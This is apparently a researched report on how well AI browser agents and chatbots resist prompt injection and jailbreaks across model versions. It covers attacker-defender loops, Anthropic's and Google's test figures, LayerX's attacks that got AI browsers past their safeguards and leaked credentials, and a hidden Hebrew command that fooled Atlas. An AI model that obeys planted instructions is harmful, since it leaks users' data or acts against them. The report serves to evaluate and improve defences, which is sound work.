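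In the calendar test, adding a warning to the end of the prompt not to reveal private information did more than retraining to reduce successful attacks. The warning cut the success rate of the branching search to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on the retrained Gemini 2.5. However, it could also stop the agent from sharing information when the user wants it to, such as giving a passport number to an airline. The tests left out the other safeguards that Google puts around the model.

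### Gains from one round to the next

Google's figures compare two models but don't show how the benefit changes over successive rounds. *RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this in two experiments, neither on browser agents. An attacking AI and a defending AI took turns, and the defender changed the system it was protecting without retraining any model.

The first experiment used a pharmacy website with ten known flaws. The attacker broke in and reported how, and the defender rewrote the faulty code. The defence success rate, which counted a fix only if the website still worked, reached 80% in the third round and 90% in the fifth. In a comparison group of AI agents that cooperated without an attacker, up to 60% of cases ended with the attack blocked but the service broken, compared with none when there was an attacker. Huang and colleagues credit the attacker's precise reports,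 which gave the defender less reason to make sweeping changes.

In the second experiment, the attacker had up to 30 attempts to get a chatbot to answer each harmful request. After each round, the defender wrote new blocking rules based on the successful jailbreaks. Over four rounds, the share of requests on which the attacker failed rose from 0% to 45%, and the average number of attempts per successful jailbreak rose from 1.5 to 11.1.

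That is a large relative gain, but the attacker still succeeded on 55% of the requests. Huang and colleagues estimate that the whole fourth round cost only $4.31 in model fees, up from $1.00 for the first.

The rules blocked almost no harmless prompts, but a language model wrote those prompts for the test, and real users' requests may be harder to tell apart from attacks. The later rules also did better against attacks from earlier rounds, unlike the naive Bayes spam filter, which began to let old tricks through again.

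The difference between the experiments fits Majumdar and Chavan's model, in which a defender can eventually block every attack if the number of possible attacks is finite. Ten flaws in one website are a finite list, but there are far more ways to word a harmful request or a prompt injection.

### Success rates across versions of Claude

Anthropic publishes prompt-injection rates with its models. In one test, an automated attacker gets 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios where the agent operates a computer through its screen. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 provides the later figures. VentureBeat reported the Opus 4.6 figures as percentages, which match whole numbers of scenarios out of 14.

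| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no added safeguards | Scenarios broken, no added safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 17.8% | 11 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.1% | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | 0.5% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |

This is fast progress for six months, even if Anthropic adjusted the test between releases. However, in a similar test on programming tasks, only 0.56% of attempts beat Opus 5, but the attacker had 200 attempts at each task and succeeded at least once on 13 of 40. That attacker had also practised on earlier models, which probably makes the newest one look more secure than it is, as Google's reused attacks did for Gemini 2.5.

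Anthropic tested browser agents in 129 scenarios with attacks by professional testers, allowing ten attempts at each. "Auto mode" adds one safeguard that scans what the agent reads for planted instructions and another that blocks actions that look dangerous.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no added safeguards | Scenarios broken, no added safeguards | Attempts that succeeded, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
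| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 3.7% | 11 of 129 | 0% |

With auto mode added, Opus 4.8 allowed one successful attempt in 1,290. Opus 5 without auto mode would have allowed about 48. As with Google's warning, a change around the model helped more than a newer model. This favours a fast defender, because a company can usually change a filter sooner than it can train and release a new model.

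The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* points out that the result of zero breaks for Opus 5 holds only with auto mode on. The test was also limited. Even if its 129 scenarios were a random sample of real situations, zero breaks would still be compatible, at the 95% level, with attackers succeeding in up to 2.3% of such situations. Anthropic's browser results don't include how often auto mode blocked legitimate actions. They also don't separate the effect of repeated attack and repair from the effect of other changes between models, so they can't show how much a loop like OpenAI's contributes.

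### When a different attacker arrives

An agent trained against one attacker may remain vulnerable to others, as Qi and colleagues found with chatbot defences. Google's calendar results are consistent with this.

More rounds don't protect the agent from attacks that the company's attacking model can't find. Suppose the model can find 80% of the attacks outsiders would use, and each round finds and repairs 30% of the findable attacks that remain (both figures are invented). The agent resists 67% of outsiders' attacks after 5 rounds and almost 80% after 20, but it can't exceed 80% however fast the company works. To get further, the company needs a different kind of attacker, such as human testers or a model from another developer.

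Anthropic's results show that the choice of attacks can reverse which model looks more robust. A second benchmark, by the security firm Gray Swan and partners, uses 1,130 attacks from a public competition. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.6% of the time against Mythos 5 and 5.9% of the time against Sonnet 5. In the browser test, however, Mythos 5's failure rate was about 30 times Sonnet 5's.

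On the same benchmark, attackers succeeded 20.8% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 20.0% against its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which is almost no improvement. This is only a rough check on OpenAI, because the benchmark doesn't test its browser agent, the figures come from a competitor, and OpenAI hasn't said whether it used the Atlas loop to train either model.

Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, reports that the security company LayerX got several AI browsers, including Atlas, to bypass their safeguards. LayerX had warned the makers between October 2025 and January 2026, according to 文少 (2026), in *ChatGPT、Anthropic等六款AI浏览器被曝安全漏洞，用户面临隐私泄露风险*. OpenAI fixed Atlas, Perplexity closed the report without acting on it, and Anthropic's fix for its Chrome extension failed when LayerX checked it. These dates overlap with OpenAI's December update, so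 it is unclear whether the attack ever worked on the retrained agent.

In August 2026 Antipov reported that a hidden command in Hebrew had also fooled Atlas and other AI browsers. Translating an attack takes almost no effort, so attackers can easily exploit any language in which a browser's defences are weaker.

### Limiting what the agent may do

Permission limits can work even when the agent fails to recognise an attack. An agent with no access to the user's email can't be tricked into sending a resignation letter from it. OpenAI advises people to keep Atlas's agent logged out of websites where possible, give it narrow tasks, and check carefully before confirming an action.

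Suppose an agent encounters injections in 1,000 tasks and 4% of the attacks succeed, so attackers hijack 40 tasks. If the agent has access to anything valuable in only a tenth of its tasks, about 4 of those hijackings can do serious harm. If attackers improve and succeed 40% of the time, they hijack 400 tasks, and about 40 of those hijackings can do serious harm. Limiting the agent's access still prevents nine-tenths of the harm, although it prevents less if attackers can target the tasks where the agent has access.

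Anthropic's first Chrome pilot, in 2025, let users restrict the agent to certain websites, required them to confirm purchases and other risky actions, and blocked the agent from financial sites. eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* reports that these limits helped cut the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%. Anthropic later improved its classifiers, and the rate fell to about 1% against an attacker that combined many known techniques, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. The two tests were different, so their results are only roughly comparable.

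A limit on an agent is most reliable when ordinary software enforces it. If the agent decides when to ask for confirmation, an attacker who controls the agent could stop it from asking. OpenAI says its agents should ask before sending an email, but doesn't explain why this safeguard failed to prevent the resignation letter in its demonstration. Human confirmation can also fail, because someone who has to confirm every step may stop reading the requests.

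Strict limits also remove much of what makes an agent useful. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, describes a setting that turns off live browsing, agent mode and deep research. This setting makes sense for someone with very sensitive data, but not for someone who wants an agent to manage their inbox. That agent has to read strangers' emails and send replies, so its safety still depends on how well and how quickly the developer repairs its defences. Limits are most useful for tasks that need less access.

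### The end of Atlas

OpenAI announced in July 2026 that it would close Atlas, with a target date of 9 August. *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026) attributes the decision to a plan to merge several products into one desktop app, not to security problems. The new app has a built-in browser that can log in to accounts, and agents can also work in a separate browser on OpenAI's servers. MediaPost's *OpenAI Shutters Its Browser Amidst Major Changes* (2026) adds that some features are moving to a Chrome extension. The risk of prompt injection has therefore moved to other products. Outsiders never got the figures they needed to judge whether Atlas became safer during its ten months.

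Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes the model as the company's most robust so far on the Gray Swan benchmark. But Anthropic still warns users of its Chrome extension that prompt injection is the biggest risk facing AI tools that use a browser.
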